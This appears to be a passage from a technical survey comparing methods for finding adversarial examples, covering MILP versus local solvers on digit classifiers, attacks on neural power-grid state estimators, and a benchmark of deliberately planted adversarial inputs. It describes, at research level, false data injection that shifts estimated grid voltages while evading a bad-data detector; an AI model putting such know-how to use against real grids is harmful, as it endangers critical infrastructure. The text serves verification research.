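*Speed vs. Guarantees* (2025) compares the two approaches in the margin form. GAMS ran the experiment and sells the modeling software it used. The test covers one digit image, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, and 30 ReLU networks with one to five hidden layers of 10 to 60 neurons. The wrong class is always the one with the second-highest score on the original image. The local solver CONOPT solved the complementarity formulation, and CPLEX solved the MILP with a limit of 4,000 seconds.

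The median time was 0.23 seconds for the nonlinear program and 12.1 seconds for the MILP. The mean was 0.41 seconds for the nonlinear program and 1,004 seconds for the MILP, which reached the time limit in seven runs. The two methods agreed on 26 of the 30 verdicts. In three of the other four cases, CONOPT found an attack while CPLEX ran out of time without finding one. In the fourth, a network with four layers of 40 neurons, CPLEX found an attack with a margin of −1.96, while CONOPT stopped at +5.49.

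Together, CONOPT and CPLEX found attacks on 27 of the 30 networks. CONOPT found 26 of them, using one run per network, and CPLEX found 24. On the 23 networks where CPLEX finished, CONOPT was always right about whether an attack existed, although it reached the lowest margin on only 11 of them. It often stopped at a local minimum where the margin wasn't the lowest possible but was still low enough for an attack.

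GAMS then ran CONOPT on the missed case from several starting points, spread evenly over the allowed region. The second run found an attack, and the fifth reached the same margin as CPLEX. The whole process took less than five seconds, while CPLEX had taken more than an hour.

This result looks more encouraging than Carlini and colleagues' experience with random steps, but the tasks differed. In the GAMS test, any negative margin at a fixed budget was enough, whereas Carlini and colleagues wanted the nearest attack. The GAMS test also found only one attack that had been missed, on one image. Its lowest margins were mostly far below zero, which makes attacks easier to find than when the nearest one is just inside the budget.

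### A population search on power grids

Local search can also miss attacks outside image classification. A power grid's control center estimates the voltages throughout the grid from meter readings. Liu and Shu (2019), in *Adversarial False Data Injection Attack Against Nonlinear AC State Estimation with ANN*, trained neural networks to do this for three standard test grids, with 9, 14 and 30 buses (the points where lines, generators and loads connect). Their attacker changes some readings to shift the estimated voltage angles as far as possible without triggering a detector that checks whether the readings fit the estimated voltages.

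Liu and Shu do not name the networks' activation function, so their results aren't clear evidence about smooth networks. Whatever the activation function, the attack is a non-convex nonlinear program because the detector uses the nonlinear power flow equations.

They compared SLSQP, the sequential quadratic programming method described earlier, with differential evolution. Differential evolution uses no gradients and keeps a population of candidate attacks. It creates each new candidate by adding the difference between two random members of the population to the best attack so far, then mixing the result with an existing candidate. The new candidate replaces the existing one only if it is better, and an attack that satisfies the detector's limit always counts as better than one that doesn't.

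When differential evolution and SLSQP had to change the same randomly chosen meters, differential evolution was more effective on all three grids. It can also choose which meters to change, which Liu and Shu's version of SLSQP can't. When it chose the meters itself, it succeeded in more than 80% of cases by changing 10% of them by up to 10%. On the 14-bus grid, it succeeded every time at every setting tested. Success meant an error of more than 1% in a voltage's magnitude or 5% in its angle.

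| Grid | Differential evolution, free choice of meters | Differential evolution, fixed meters | SLSQP, fixed meters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-bus | 0.25–0.45 s | 0.12–0.4 s | 0.04–0.6 s |
| 14-bus | 0.5–1.7 s | 0.06–0.6 s | 0.14–1.0 s |
| 30-bus | 1.5–2.7 s | 0.3–3.0 s | 0.26–2.2 s |

Liu and Shu attribute this to differential evolution bringing new variety into each generation, while SLSQP explores only the neighborhood of its current point. The objective may also have hurt SLSQP, which assumes smooth functions. The objective is the largest absolute change in any angle, so it has kinks where a different angle becomes the largest and where no angle has changed. Liu and Shu also don't describe restarting SLSQP, so the comparison is between one local search and a population of searches.

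Neither method can prove that no better attack exists, so the experiment shows that SLSQP missed better attacks but not how many attacks both methods missed. Differential evolution certainly missed some. On the 30-bus grid, it did worse when it could change 20% of the meters than when it could change 10%. The best attack can't get worse with more meters, because the attacker can leave the extra ones alone. Liu and Shu suggest that the larger search space needed more attempts.

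### Smooth networks with partial answers

For a few smooth networks, proofs limit how many attacks PGD can have missed. GenBaB's proofs show that PGD missed none on the power grid planning benchmark described earlier. The certificates of Entesari and colleagues show that it can have missed relatively few on their network trained for low curvature.

The limits are much weaker for the image classifiers in Shi and colleagues' main tests. PGD had found no attack on any of those images, so any image that GenBaB left unresolved could have an attack that PGD missed. There could be up to 18 such images per 100 for the smaller GELU network and up to 76 for the larger sigmoid network, but there could also be none for either.

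The competition benchmark for vision transformers contains only images without a known attack. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that none of the competing verifiers found an attack on any of these instances in 2023. This suggests that PGD rarely missed an attack or that the verifiers were no better at finding the ones it missed. Verifiers often begin with a gradient attack themselves and turn to the search that takes more compute only if it fails, so we can't tell from α,β-CROWN's counterexamples in the 2026 competition how many a gradient attack would have missed.

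*SoundnessBench* does show that gradient attacks can fail on smooth networks. It contains 206 hidden adversarial examples in 26 networks, including sigmoid and tanh networks and vision transformers. The team planted them during training with two competing goals:

- The network must misclassify a chosen input near each selected training example, but only by a limited margin. A large margin made the planted input easier for attacks to find.
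- The network must resist the perturbations that a gradient attack finds. Training used the perturbations from several recent rounds, because resisting only the newest one often undid earlier progress.

The team then ran a stronger attack and discarded every planted example it found. The miss rate on the remaining examples is therefore high by design, and we can infer nothing from it about networks that nobody has tampered with. But it does show that a smooth activation does not protect against deliberately hidden attacks.

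### How far the ReLU results carry over

The valleys that trap a local search on a ReLU network can also exist on a smooth one. Replacing every ReLU with a steep softplus can change the margin only slightly, as in the 3-SAT network above. A ridge between the search and the attack remains after the replacement if it is more than twice as high as that change. Smoothness alone therefore can't guarantee a low miss rate.

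Smooth activations avoid the failures caused by kinks, such as the 5% of cases in which IPOPT found no useful attack on an embedded ReLU network. In this respect, ReLU results may overstate the problem for smooth networks. But sigmoid and tanh flatten out on both sides. At an input of 5, the slope of tanh is about 0.0002, so a search that starts with many neurons in these flat regions gets almost no information about which direction to move. Biggio and colleagues' attacks on sigmoid networks stalled for a related reason. GELU and SiLU flatten out only on the negative side, as ReLU does, so they should be less prone to this.

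A network's size and training probably affect the miss rate more than its activation function does. The exact comparisons use digit classifiers with a few dozen to several thousand ReLUs, and Tjeng and colleagues' convolutional networks were trained with a method that makes robustness easier to prove. There is no particular reason to expect the same miss rate on a large network with ordinary training.

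At larger sizes, we can usually compare local methods only with one another. PyGRANSO found few attacks that a well-tuned PGD had missed, which is a good sign because the two methods search differently. But both follow gradients, and in Carlini and colleagues' hardest cases, the gradient led away from the nearest attack. Both methods can therefore miss the same attack, and we couldn't detect this by comparing their results.
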